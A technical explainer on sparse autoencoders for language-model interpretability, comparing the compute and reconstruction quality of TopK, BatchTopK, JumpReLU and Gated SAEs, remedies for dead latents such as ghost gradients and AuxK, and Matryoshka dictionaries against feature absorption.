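By their FLOP formulas, sparse decoding reduces a cross-layer transcoder's arithmetic about 56-fold at 32,768 latents per layer, the width in their main comparison. The reduction can exceed the sixfold limit for SAEs because decoders hold nearly all of the transcoder's weights. But the training step became only 2.9 times faster, and about 70% of the time saved came from dividing the decoder differently, which doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

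## Do TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU save compute, or reconstruct better for the same compute?

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU mainly lower reconstruction error at a given width and L0. A training step takes nearly the same arithmetic as it does with ReLU, because the encoder still scores every latent before the activation function picks the active ones. TopK and BatchTopK also let the researcher set L0 before training starts.

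### Gated SAEs, the predecessor

In 2024, to avoid activation shrinkage, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, confined the L1 penalty to the choice of latents. Their encoder computes

$$z = \mathbf{1}\big[W_{gate}\,u + b_{gate} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{mag}\,u + b_{mag}\big), \qquad u = x - b_{pre}.$$

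The bracket equals 1 for each latent whose gate score is positive and 0 for the others, and the ReLU part supplies the value. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate scores. A yes-or-no gate passes no gradient back, so the gate scores are also trained to reconstruct the activation by themselves, through a frozen copy of the decoder. Each row of $W_{mag}$ is a rescaled copy of the same row of $W_{gate}$, which limits the extra parameters to two per latent.

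The additional reconstruction runs the decoder a second time. The researchers estimated that this adds up to 50% more compute, so they compared Gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs that were 50% wider. Counted against the six computations of a dense training step, the increase is only a third, because the frozen decoder needs no weight gradient. If anything, the comparison therefore favoured the ReLU SAEs. The Gated SAEs still preserved more of the language model's prediction quality at the same L0, and they needed about half as many active latents for comparable quality. The largest language model tested had 7 billion parameters.

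The two matrices in a Gated encoder share their rows, so the encoder is equivalent to a single matrix followed by a threshold. JumpReLU SAEs use this single-matrix form directly.

### How each function selects latents

Let $p_i$ be the pre-activation of latent *i*. With TopK, Gao and colleagues keep the *k* largest pre-activations of each token:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest of } p_1,\dots,p_M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

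The loss is just the reconstruction error. The TopK autoencoder also drops the encoder offset $b_{enc}$, which slowed convergence slightly but did not affect the final error. TopK then acts as a threshold that varies by token so that exactly *k* latents pass.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch. For a batch of *B* tokens, BatchTopK keeps the *k*·*B* largest of the *B*·*M* pre-activations. L0 is still *k* on average, but one token can have many more active latents than another.

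This rule makes a token's code depend on the other tokens in its batch, which is awkward once training is over. At inference Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it with one fixed threshold for all latents, the average over many batches of the smallest value that survived:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\min\{z_{ti} : z_{ti} > 0\}\big],$$

where $z_{ti}$ is the value of latent *i* on token *t*. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still follows this recipe, with exact batch-wide selection in training and a threshold afterwards.

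JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, applied to SAEs, has a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for every latent and learns it during training:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad L = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_0 .$$

The penalty $\|z\|_0$ counts the active latents. Unlike the L1 penalty, it does not grow with their values, so it causes no shrinkage.

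Ordinary gradient descent cannot train these thresholds. On any given batch, a tiny change in $\theta_i$ almost never switches a latent on or off, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. The average loss over all text does change smoothly, because raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off on a small fraction of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out the slope:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \mid p_i=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,\rho_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x}).$$

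Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $\rho_i(\theta_i)$ is the probability density of its pre-activations at the threshold, and $I_i$ is the error that switching the latent off would add. Gradient descent lowers the threshold when $I_i$ is larger than λ, so the latent fires more often, and raises the threshold when $I_i$ is smaller.

To estimate this slope, training uses only the tokens whose pre-activation falls within a narrow window of width ε around the threshold, and each contributes $(I_i-\lambda)/\varepsilon$. This is a straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the real jump, and the backward pass uses an approximate slope because the jump has no gradient. If one token in a thousand lands in a latent's window, a batch of 4,096 tokens gives about four samples for that latent's threshold. Narrowing the window reduces the estimate's bias but makes it noisier.

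The L0 penalty sends no gradient to the encoder or decoder weights, so they learn only from the reconstruction loss, as in a TopK SAE. The thresholds control sparsity.

### One batch worked by hand

The toy dictionary from the first section has decoder directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). With *k* = 1 and a batch of three tokens, TopK can keep one latent per token and BatchTopK can keep three across the whole batch.

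| Activation | Positive pre-activations | TopK keeps | Squared error | BatchTopK keeps | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.4, 3.7) | 5 and 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.25 |
| (3.4, 1.2) | 3 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 and 2 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | nothing | 0.25 |
| Total | | 3 latents | 4.25 | 3 latents | 0.5 |

Both codes have an L0 of 1. BatchTopK has the lower error because it uses a latent on the middle token, where it removes 4 units of error, instead of on the last token, where it would remove only 0.25. I chose tokens that differ a lot, which makes the advantage larger than it would usually be.

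The smallest surviving value in this batch is 2. If the smallest surviving value in another batch were 1.4, the fixed threshold used at inference would be their average, 1.7. The middle token would keep both of its latents, as it did in training. A token whose only positive pre-activation is 1.5 would have no active latents at inference, although it would have kept one in the second batch during training.

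JumpReLU gives the same code as BatchTopK here if λ = 1. The first two decoder directions are perpendicular and have length one, so keeping a latent with pre-activation *p* removes *p*² of squared error and adds λ to the loss. The best threshold is therefore √λ = 1, which keeps the pre-activations 5, 3 and 2.

No single λ could produce the TopK code. TopK drops a latent worth 4 on the middle token, which requires λ above 4, but keeps a latent worth 0.25 on the last token, which requires λ below 0.25. *Priors in Time* (2025) states the general result that TopK corresponds to a sparsity constraint with a separate multiplier for each token, and BatchTopK to one with a common multiplier for the batch.

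*AbsTopK* (2025) similarly relates ReLU to an L1 penalty, and TopK and JumpReLU to an L0 penalty. It gives this difference as the reason TopK and JumpReLU reconstruct better than ReLU.

### What the selection adds to a training step

JumpReLU adds one parameter per latent, its threshold, to a ReLU SAE. For an SAE with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, this adds 131,072 parameters to the 940 million weights.

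TopK and BatchTopK add a partial sort, which takes little arithmetic. Computing one pre-activation on Gemma 2 2B takes 4,608 FLOPs, so a sort that handled each pre-activation ten times would add about 0.2% to the encoder's forward pass. The sort can take a larger share of the running time, because it consists mostly of comparisons and memory traffic. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the TopK operation relatively expensive, and for their own TopK SAEs they used an approximate routine that ran much faster than exact selection and gave similar results.

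They argue that JumpReLU is more efficient to train than TopK because it compares each pre-activation with its own threshold and needs neither a sort nor an auxiliary loss, but they give no step times to support this. Balagansky and colleagues report step times for TopK and their own variant of it, but not for BatchTopK or JumpReLU.

Bussmann and colleagues give no step times either. BatchTopK selects latents across the whole batch. With 4,096 tokens, 16,384 latents and *k* = 32, it has to find the 131,072 largest of 67 million values. With the batch size of 131,072 tokens that Gao and colleagues used and a dictionary of 65,536 latents, it would have to search 8.6 billion pre-activations. If the tokens are split across several GPUs, the GPUs must either share one cut-off or each apply its own.

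Gao et al. estimate that the auxiliary loss that keeps TopK latents from going dead adds about 10% to the compute. However, sparse kernels work best with TopK's fixed *k*, and BatchTopK fixes only the total number of active latents in the batch.

### Error at equal width and L0

Since the three functions need nearly the same FLOPs at a given width, comparing them at matched width also comes close to comparing them at matched FLOPs. Four papers made such comparisons:

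| Study | Subject model and layer | Width | Training tokens | Functions compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 8; GPT-4 | 32,768 and 131,072, among others | 51 billion for the ReLU baseline on GPT-2 small | TopK, ReLU, ProLU, Gated |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, layers 9, 20 and 31 | 131,072 | 8 billion | JumpReLU, TopK, Gated |
| Bussmann and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 3,072 to 24,576 | 1 billion | BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU |
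| Bussmann and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 1 billion | BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU |
| Balagansky and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 1 billion | TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, a hierarchical TopK |

Gao and colleagues found that, at 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU (an earlier threshold function) and about the same error as Gated SAEs. They also measured how much the subject model's predictions worsened when its activations were replaced with the reconstructions. On GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents, TopK worsened predictions less than every other function. The GPT-4 runs gave consistent results, though the team had less confidence in them.

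Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in each of three layers and checked that they had all converged. At equal L0, the JumpReLU SAEs damaged the subject model's predictions less than the Gated SAEs did, and as much as or slightly less than the TopK SAEs did. People who rated 405 latents without knowing which kind of SAE each came from found the three kinds similarly interpretable.

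On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had a lower error than TopK at most widths, and it beat JumpReLU at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, it again had the lowest error at *k* = 16, 32 and 64. But when the reconstruction replaced the activation, BatchTopK harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU at *k* = 16 and more at 32 and 64.

Bussmann and colleagues trained their JumpReLU baseline with three penalty values per model and an eighth of the tokens that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used. A better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap in error. The ranking of BatchTopK and JumpReLU is therefore uncertain, but the advantage of the newer functions over ReLU is well supported.

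Later work gives reasons to be cautious about small differences in error. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds, including ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated, on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. They scored the SAEs on eight measures and found that lower error at equal L0 did not reliably bring better results on practical tasks.

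The rest of the training recipe can also matter more than the activation function. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of the same width, about 18,000 latents, on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. Intervening on single latents did somewhat more damage with JumpReLU, whereas TopK had appeared to do more damage in a comparison across different subject models. The difference was much larger between two sets of JumpReLU SAEs trained with different recipes, with a median degradation on a log₂ scale of 0.51 for Gemma Scope and 2.06 for the community-trained set.

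### How much compute a lower error is worth

A small drop in error can be worth a lot of compute, because widening a dictionary lowers the error only slowly. For TopK SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4 activations, Gao and colleagues fitted the normalised error as

$$L(M,k) = e^{-0.50\,+\,0.26\ln k\,-\,0.017\ln M\,-\,0.042\ln k\ln M} + e^{-1.32\,-\,0.085\ln k}.$$

At *k* = 128, this gives an error of 0.428 for 16,384 latents and 0.393 for 32,768. Doubling the width doubles the FLOPs per token but lowers the error by only 8%. An activation function that lowered the error by 8% with no extra compute would therefore match the error of a dictionary twice as wide, at half the FLOPs per token. The saving over a full run would be larger, because wider dictionaries also need more tokens to converge.

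This estimate holds for one family of subject models, and another activation function may scale differently. It also considers only reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare errors across widths, because researchers train SAEs for their latents, and the narrower dictionary has half as many.

At L0 = 128, error fell faster with width for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs. A ReLU SAE therefore needs a growing multiple of the TopK SAE's width to reach the same error, and the compute that TopK saves over ReLU grows with scale. The papers don't show a comparable saving between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, whose errors are much closer together.

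### Choosing L0 in advance

TopK and BatchTopK set L0 directly through *k*. With JumpReLU or an L1 penalty, L0 depends on λ, and Bussmann and colleagues consider having to search for the right λ a major drawback. They also point out that the original JumpReLU comparison used the SAEs closest to each target sparsity, so it sometimes compared SAEs with quite different L0.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already proposed a remedy, a penalty that aims at a chosen level:

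$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|z\|_0}{L_0^{target}}-1\right)^2 .$$

On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with λ = 1, it produced SAEs with an L0 close to the target and a trade-off between sparsity and quality similar to that of ordinary JumpReLU SAEs. JumpReLU can therefore also avoid much of the search.

A researcher who can set L0 directly still has to choose its value. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE trained at the wrong L0 learns incorrect features. If so, a researcher who does not know the right L0 still has to train SAEs at several values, and setting *k* only ensures that each one reaches its intended L0.

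### Objections to each function

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that forcing every token to use exactly *k* latents is probably wasteful, and would have preferred to fix only the average. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for the same view. It considers autoencoders that divide the activation space into regions and apply a separate linear map in each. The most accurate one keeps a direction in a region only if the variance along it exceeds a threshold λ, so it uses more directions where the data vary in more ways. Such an autoencoder is not an SAE, because its directions have unrelated meanings in different regions, but it shows why the same number of directions should not suit every input.

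BatchTopK SAEs do vary the number of active latents from token to token. Bussmann and colleagues found tokens with a single active latent and others with more than 80. The beginning-of-sequence token, which carries little information, accounts for a peak at the low end. But JumpReLU also lets the number vary, and it reconstructed only slightly better than TopK on Gemma 2 9B, which suggests that fixing *k* hurts reconstruction little there.

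Replacing an SAE's training rule with a fixed threshold at inference can change how well it reconstructs. Balagansky and colleagues evaluated SAEs trained at an L0 of 64 both with TopK and with a threshold chosen to give the same average L0. The threshold lowered the TopK SAE's explained variance from 0.8577 to 0.8511, which raises its error by 4.6%. It raised the BatchTopK SAE's explained variance by 0.0013. Switching to a threshold therefore hurts an SAE trained with a fixed *k* per token, but not one trained with BatchTopK, which needs the threshold at inference.

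TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that these latents tend to be less interpretable. They make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,072 latents, or fewer than 79, but they account for a larger share of L0, the average number of active latents per token, because they fire so often. For example, 50 such latents would add at least five to L0.

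Rajamanoharan and colleagues expect that a modified JumpReLU loss could discourage these latents, but add that this might push the error back towards that of Gated SAEs. Part of the newer functions' advantage may therefore come from these unwanted latents.

JumpReLU also has two settings that TopK lacks, the window width ε and the initial threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set both to 0.001, after scaling the activations to a mean squared length of one, and report that these values worked for language models ranging from one layer to Gemma 2 9B. They also raised λ gradually over the first 10,000 steps. Replacing the rectangular window with other shapes made little difference.

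Some later versions of JumpReLU do use an auxiliary loss. The JumpReLU SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong* follow a later setup from Anthropic, which adds a small penalty on the pre-activations of dead latents. JumpReLU's learned thresholds can also be fragile when training uses lower numerical precision.

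## How much compute goes into latents that never fire?

The encoder computes a value for every latent on every token, so a dead latent, one that never fires, takes as much encoder arithmetic as a live one. Sparse kernels skip most of the other work for inactive latents, but live latents are also inactive on nearly every token, so the share of compute spent on dead latents hardly changes. A dead latent also takes up as much memory as a live one.

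The compute per live latent measures this waste. If training takes *S* FLOPs per token and a fraction δ of the *M* latents is dead, each live latent costs

$$\frac{S}{M(1-\delta)}$$

Researchers usually count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. If a fraction δ of a dictionary's latents are dead, training it takes 1/(1 − δ) times as many FLOPs per token as training a dictionary with the same number of live latents and no dead ones.

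In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three ReLU dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, and the share of dead latents rose steeply with width. Gao and colleagues kept that share to 7% in their 16-million-latent dictionary by using a particular initialisation and an auxiliary loss. When they used no remedies in a test on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of the latents died.

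| Subject model and SAE | Width | Dead | Live latents | Compute per live latent, relative to none dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, ReLU | 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1.02× |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, ReLU | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.5× |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, ReLU | 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 2.9× |
| GPT-4, TopK with remedies | 16 million | 7% | 15 million | 1.08× |
| GPT-2 small, TopK without remedies | 2 million | up to 90% | 0.2 million | up to 10× |

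OpenAI's dictionary was narrower than Anthropic's largest but had more live latents. The subject models and activation functions differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the remedies. Returns fell quickly across Anthropic's three runs. Going from 4.2 to 34 million latents added 29 million encoder rows but only 9 million live latents, or about 3.3 rows for each live latent gained. The largest run's 22 million dead rows took about 44 GFLOPs per token for every thousand activation dimensions, in the encoder's forward pass alone.

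The training loss does little to discourage dead latents. Reconstruction error falls only slowly as a dictionary gets wider, so a dictionary with half its latents dead can have almost as low an error as one with none dead.

### Why latents die

A latent that does not fire on any input gets no gradient in its encoder row or decoder column, because its value is zero and it does not affect the reconstruction. It can fire again only if other parameters change.

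Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal notes on preliminary work, argues that the L1 penalty switches latents off before they learn a useful direction. If a latent's decoder direction does not help the reconstruction, the gradient makes the latent fire less every time it fires. In the widest dictionaries of 2023, most latents fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning.

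TopK has no L1 penalty, but a latent can still die if its score is never among the *k* largest. A smaller *k* makes this more likely. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) measured this effect in autoencoders with 9,216 latents, trained on Gemini text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages for search. About 29% of the latents were dead at *k* = 64, 14% at 128 and 4% at 256.

Many latents are dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split each latent's score into a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

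$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu),$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's encoder row and μ is the mean activation. Suppose one coordinate is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A weight of −0.01 on that coordinate then subtracts 10 from every score, and the latent never fires. A weight of +0.01 makes it fire on everything.

For randomly initialised rows, the constant part varies between latents in proportion to ‖μ‖, and the varying part in proportion to ‖σ‖, the length of the vector of standard deviations. With γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, the predicted fraction of latents whose score is never positive is

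$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution and *C* is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 tokens, the size of the largest fluctuation to expect. For γ = 1 this is about one in 100,000, and for γ = 8 it is 30%. The fraction that never reaches the top *k* is approximately Φ(*t* − *C*/γ), where *t* is the point on the normal curve that a fraction *k*/*M* exceeds. With γ = 8, *k* = 64 and 8,192 latents, this gives 97%. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ ranked the initial death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for latents that ReLU silences and 0.89 for those that lose out in TopK.

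The worst cases were protein and vision models. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents on every language model they tested, so a large mean is probably not the main reason latents die in the dictionaries in the table. Latents can also die when a method routes inputs unevenly between separate blocks.

### Resampling and ghost gradients

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically resets the weights of dead latents and points them towards directions with high reconstruction error. Resampling adds little computation because it happens only a few times per run. Gao and colleagues resampled four times in their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small, which ended with about as many dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer. But these baselines trained on about 51 billion tokens. Anthropic reported in January 2024 that over half the latents in very large SAEs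 could easily be dead even with resampling.

The same note introduced ghost gradients, which add a term to the loss in every training step:

1. Compute the ordinary reconstruction and its error.
2. Run the SAE again with only the dead latents (those silent for 2 million tokens), replacing ReLU with an exponential.
3. Scale the output to half the length of the reconstruction error.
4. Measure the squared distance between this output and the error.
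5. Rescale that distance to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

The exponential lets a gradient reach a dead latent. At a pre-activation of −3, ReLU's value and slope are both 0, while the exponential's are both 0.05, so the gradient can raise the pre-activation. Steps 3 and 5 treat the scale factors as constants.

Ghost gradients left very few latents dead, often none, but roughly doubled the SAE's compute. They therefore use less compute per live latent than resampling only when resampling leaves more than about half the latents dead.

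The benefit of ghost gradients did not last. A month later, Anthropic found a bug that had applied them to every latent at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones in early experiments. By March 2024, after other changes to training, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful gains from several of its earlier techniques and had revised its view of ghost gradients.

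### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

In April 2024 Anthropic replaced both methods with a recipe that adds no compute. It starts each encoder row in the same direction as its latent's decoder column. Training then adjusts the two matrices separately, whereas Cunningham and colleagues used a single shared matrix.

A short calculation suggests why initialising each encoder row to match its decoder direction helps. If a latent with value *z* and a unit-length decoder direction *d* fires alone, it changes the squared error by *z*² − 2*z*(*d*·*u*), where *u* is the centred activation. When the encoder row equals *d*, *z* = *d*·*u* and the change is −*z*², so firing always lowers the error. When the encoder and decoder directions are independent and random, *d*·*u* is about zero on average, so firing usually raises the error and the gradient pushes the latent to stop firing.

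Anthropic reported under 1% dead latents with this recipe, which also raises the L1 penalty gradually over the first 5% of training and lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20%. The team did not test every change separately. The recipe worked less well at larger widths. When Templeton and colleagues followed it on Claude 3 Sonnet, 35% of latents were dead at a width of 4.2 million and 65% at 34 million.

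### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues combined the same initialisation with an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It trains dead latents to model whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. With *e* = *x* − $\hat{x}$ as the error of the main reconstruction,

$$\hat{e} = W_{dec}\,z_{dead}, \qquad L_{total} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2 ,$$

where $z_{dead}$ keeps only the $k_{aux}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations. Typical settings are $k_{aux}$ = 512 (a power of two near half the activation size), α = 1/32, and a threshold of 10 million silent tokens. Training was not very sensitive to $k_{aux}$ or α. At large scale the auxiliary loss occasionally produced invalid numbers, and the team set it to zero when this happened.

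AuxK needs far less compute than ghost gradients because the encoder has already scored the dead latents, and only a few hundred of them go through the decoder. Gao and colleagues put the extra compute at about 10%. With sparse kernels, the four remaining operations take 8·$k_{aux}$·*d* FLOPs per token. For $k_{aux}$ = 512, that equals 12.5% of the encoder's forward pass at 16,384 latents and 3% at 65,536. If AuxK adds 10% and revives every dead latent, it lowers the compute per live latent when more than about 9% of latents would otherwise have died.

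The 90% figure comes from a test on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents and *k* = 32. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to combining AuxK with the transpose initialisation. With either technique or both, the number of dead latents usually spiked early and then fell during training. In a separate test with about 130,000 latents, the initialisation also lowered the reconstruction error substantially.

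AuxK is still in common use. *Explanations that Transfer* used it to cut the share of dead latents on Gemini embeddings from 29% to 0.4% at *k* = 64. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes a version that uses 256 dead latents and left at most 3 of 16,384 latents dead. The AuxK gradient also reaches the shared offset $b_{pre}$, so reviving a few latents can change the scores of all the others.

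How many dead latents AuxK prevents depends on the length of training as well as on width. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), SAEs with only 16,384 latents, trained without AuxK on 50 million tokens from Qwen3-8B, had 61% to 83% of their latents dead, depending on the layer. On Gemma 2 2B the range was 54% to 69%. With AuxK, nearly all latents were alive. Simon and colleagues did not have this problem with language models, perhaps partly because they trained for much longer, a million steps.

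AuxK takes longer to work in very sparse SAEs. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that SAEs with low *k* needed much more data to reduce the number of dead latents, especially when the dictionary was wide, and that some never finished reducing it. The 10% figure does not include the compute needed to train on this extra data.

### Remedies since 2025

For JumpReLU dictionaries, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) recommends a small penalty on latents that don't fire, which pulls them back towards their thresholds. The team found this extremely helpful against dead latents. They also set each encoder bias so that every latent fires on a fraction 10,000/*M* of tokens at the start of training, where *M* is the number of latents, so about 10,000 latents are active per token.

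Neither measure works well with sparse kernels, which save little compute while thousands of latents are active. The name "pre-act loss" suggests that the penalty's gradient reaches the encoder row of every inactive latent. If so, the encoder gradient is dense too, and the arithmetic that remains with sparse kernels roughly doubles.

Unlike ghost gradients, AuxK gives no gradient to dead latents with negative scores, because it applies ReLU to them. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mostly stops live latents from dying as others adjust, and does little for latents that start out dead because of the mean. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the ReLU in AuxK with a leaky version that has a small slope below zero. In a synthetic check, this restored a gradient to latents that had none.

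Subtracting the mean can prevent latents from dying, rather than reviving them afterwards. Simon and colleagues initialize $b_{pre}$ at the geometric median of the activations, which adds no compute during training. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centring. Bricken and colleagues and Gao and colleagues had also initialized $b_{pre}$ this way, but Anthropic's later recipes start it at zero. Centring failed on Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance, and about 58% of latents stayed dead.

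The learning rate matters too. Gao and colleagues noticed that lower rates, or lowering the rate late in training, left fewer dead latents, though they did not test this systematically. Simon and colleagues found that death rates varied widely with the learning rate without centring, but stayed low with centring. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* improved its baselines' recovery of features with resampling, learning-rate decay and similar changes, but it also retuned the baselines' sparsity, so it is unclear how much each change helped.

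### Whether live latents are useful

The number of dead latents depends on the text used to count them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) sampled 1,850 latents from Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, listed as dead. Prompts based on each latent's effect on the model's output activated 62% of the residual-stream latents but only 9% of the MLP latents. Many of the residual-stream latents were therefore rarely active rather than useless, and the latents that the prompts activated were often easy to interpret.

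Latents that rarely fire can be valuable. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no visible correlation between how often a latent fired and how interpretable it was. One of the clearest latents, for a raised half of the diaphragm, fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples. But a latent can also fire rarely because training went badly. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, BatchTopK SAEs had more dead latents at an L0 of 15 despite an auxiliary loss. These latents still fired occasionally, and the researchers suspect that the SAEs had settled into poor solutions.

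A low dead count is weak evidence of quality by itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values. The frozen versions had at most 1% dead latents, and their latents scored nearly as high on automated interpretability as those of the trained SAEs. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, two kinds of SAE differed by 14.6% in sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a labelled property, although both had at least 99% of their latents alive.

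The best evidence that preventing dead latents saves compute at equal quality comes from ESM3. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts each SAE captured with at least one latent. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents, which uses four times the arithmetic per token, captured 73. But ESM3 has an unusually large mean, and centring barely changed the number of dead latents on GPT-2 and Pythia, whose means are small.

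## What do Matryoshka dictionaries cost, and what do they buy?

Matryoshka SAEs take about 50% longer to train than ordinary SAEs and reconstruct slightly worse, but their general latents miss far fewer of the cases they should cover. Missed cases become a worse problem as dictionaries get wider, so a wider dictionary can have less reliable latents.

### How wide dictionaries lose their general latents

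As a dictionary grows, a general latent can split into several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE on Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Splitting like this does little harm when both latents are easy to find.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "starts with L" latent and a "Lion" latent. Both should fire on "Lion", but with absorption only the "Lion" latent does, and its decoder direction also carries the first-letter information. The general latent now fires on words that start with L, except "Lion", although its strongest examples still look like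 those of a clean "starts with L" latent.

The sparsity constraint favors this. Suppose that "starts with L" is the direction (1, 0) and whatever is specific to lions is (0, 1), so that "Lion" has the activation (1, 1) and other L-words have (1, 0). A dictionary with these two directions needs two active latents for "Lion". If the second decoder direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, the second latent can reconstruct "Lion" by itself with the value 1.41. Giving the first latent the encoder row (1, −1) keeps it off for "Lion" and on for the other L-words. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, but the absorbing one uses one latent for "Lion" instead of two, and its L1 penalty there is 1.41 instead of 2.

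Chanin and colleagues traced a real case in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. One latent fires on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" fires instead. The "short" latent is only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect on how the model spelled the word.

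To measure absorption, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the model's activations to recognise each first letter. They looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but the letter's own latents missed, and checked whether a single other latent was responsible for the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of tokens that met both conditions divided by the number the probe classified correctly. It rose with width and sparsity, and it was above zero in every language-model SAE they tested. They consider it an underestimate, because it ignores latents that fire only weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

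### Nested prefixes

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, make the early latents useful on their own. They choose several sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = M$ and require the first $m_j$ latents, called a prefix, to reconstruct the activation without the rest. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The loss adds up the errors of all the prefixes:

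$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\|x-\hat{x}_j\|_2^2 + \alpha L_{aux}, \qquad \hat{x}_j = b_{pre} + \sum_{i\le m_j} z_i\,d_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is the value of latent *i*, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $L_{aux}$ is the auxiliary loss for dead latents.

In the example, suppose the first prefix contains only the "starts with L" latent. If that latent stays off for "Lion", the prefix reconstructs (0, 0), with an error of 2. If it fires, the prefix reconstructs (1, 0), with an error of 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on every "Lion" token, and it reduces the total loss only if the latent it frees removes more error than that elsewhere.

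With prefixes of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, one training step works as follows:

1. The encoder scores all 32,768 latents once, and BatchTopK selects the active ones once.
2. The decoder adds up the contributions of active latents among the first 2,048, which gives $\hat{x}_1$. Adding those of the next 6,144 gives $\hat{x}_2$, and adding those of the last 24,576 gives $\hat{x}_3$.
3. The program computes three errors, one for each reconstruction.
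4. In the backward pass, the first group of latents learns from the sum of all three errors, the second group from the last two, and the third group only from the error of the full reconstruction.

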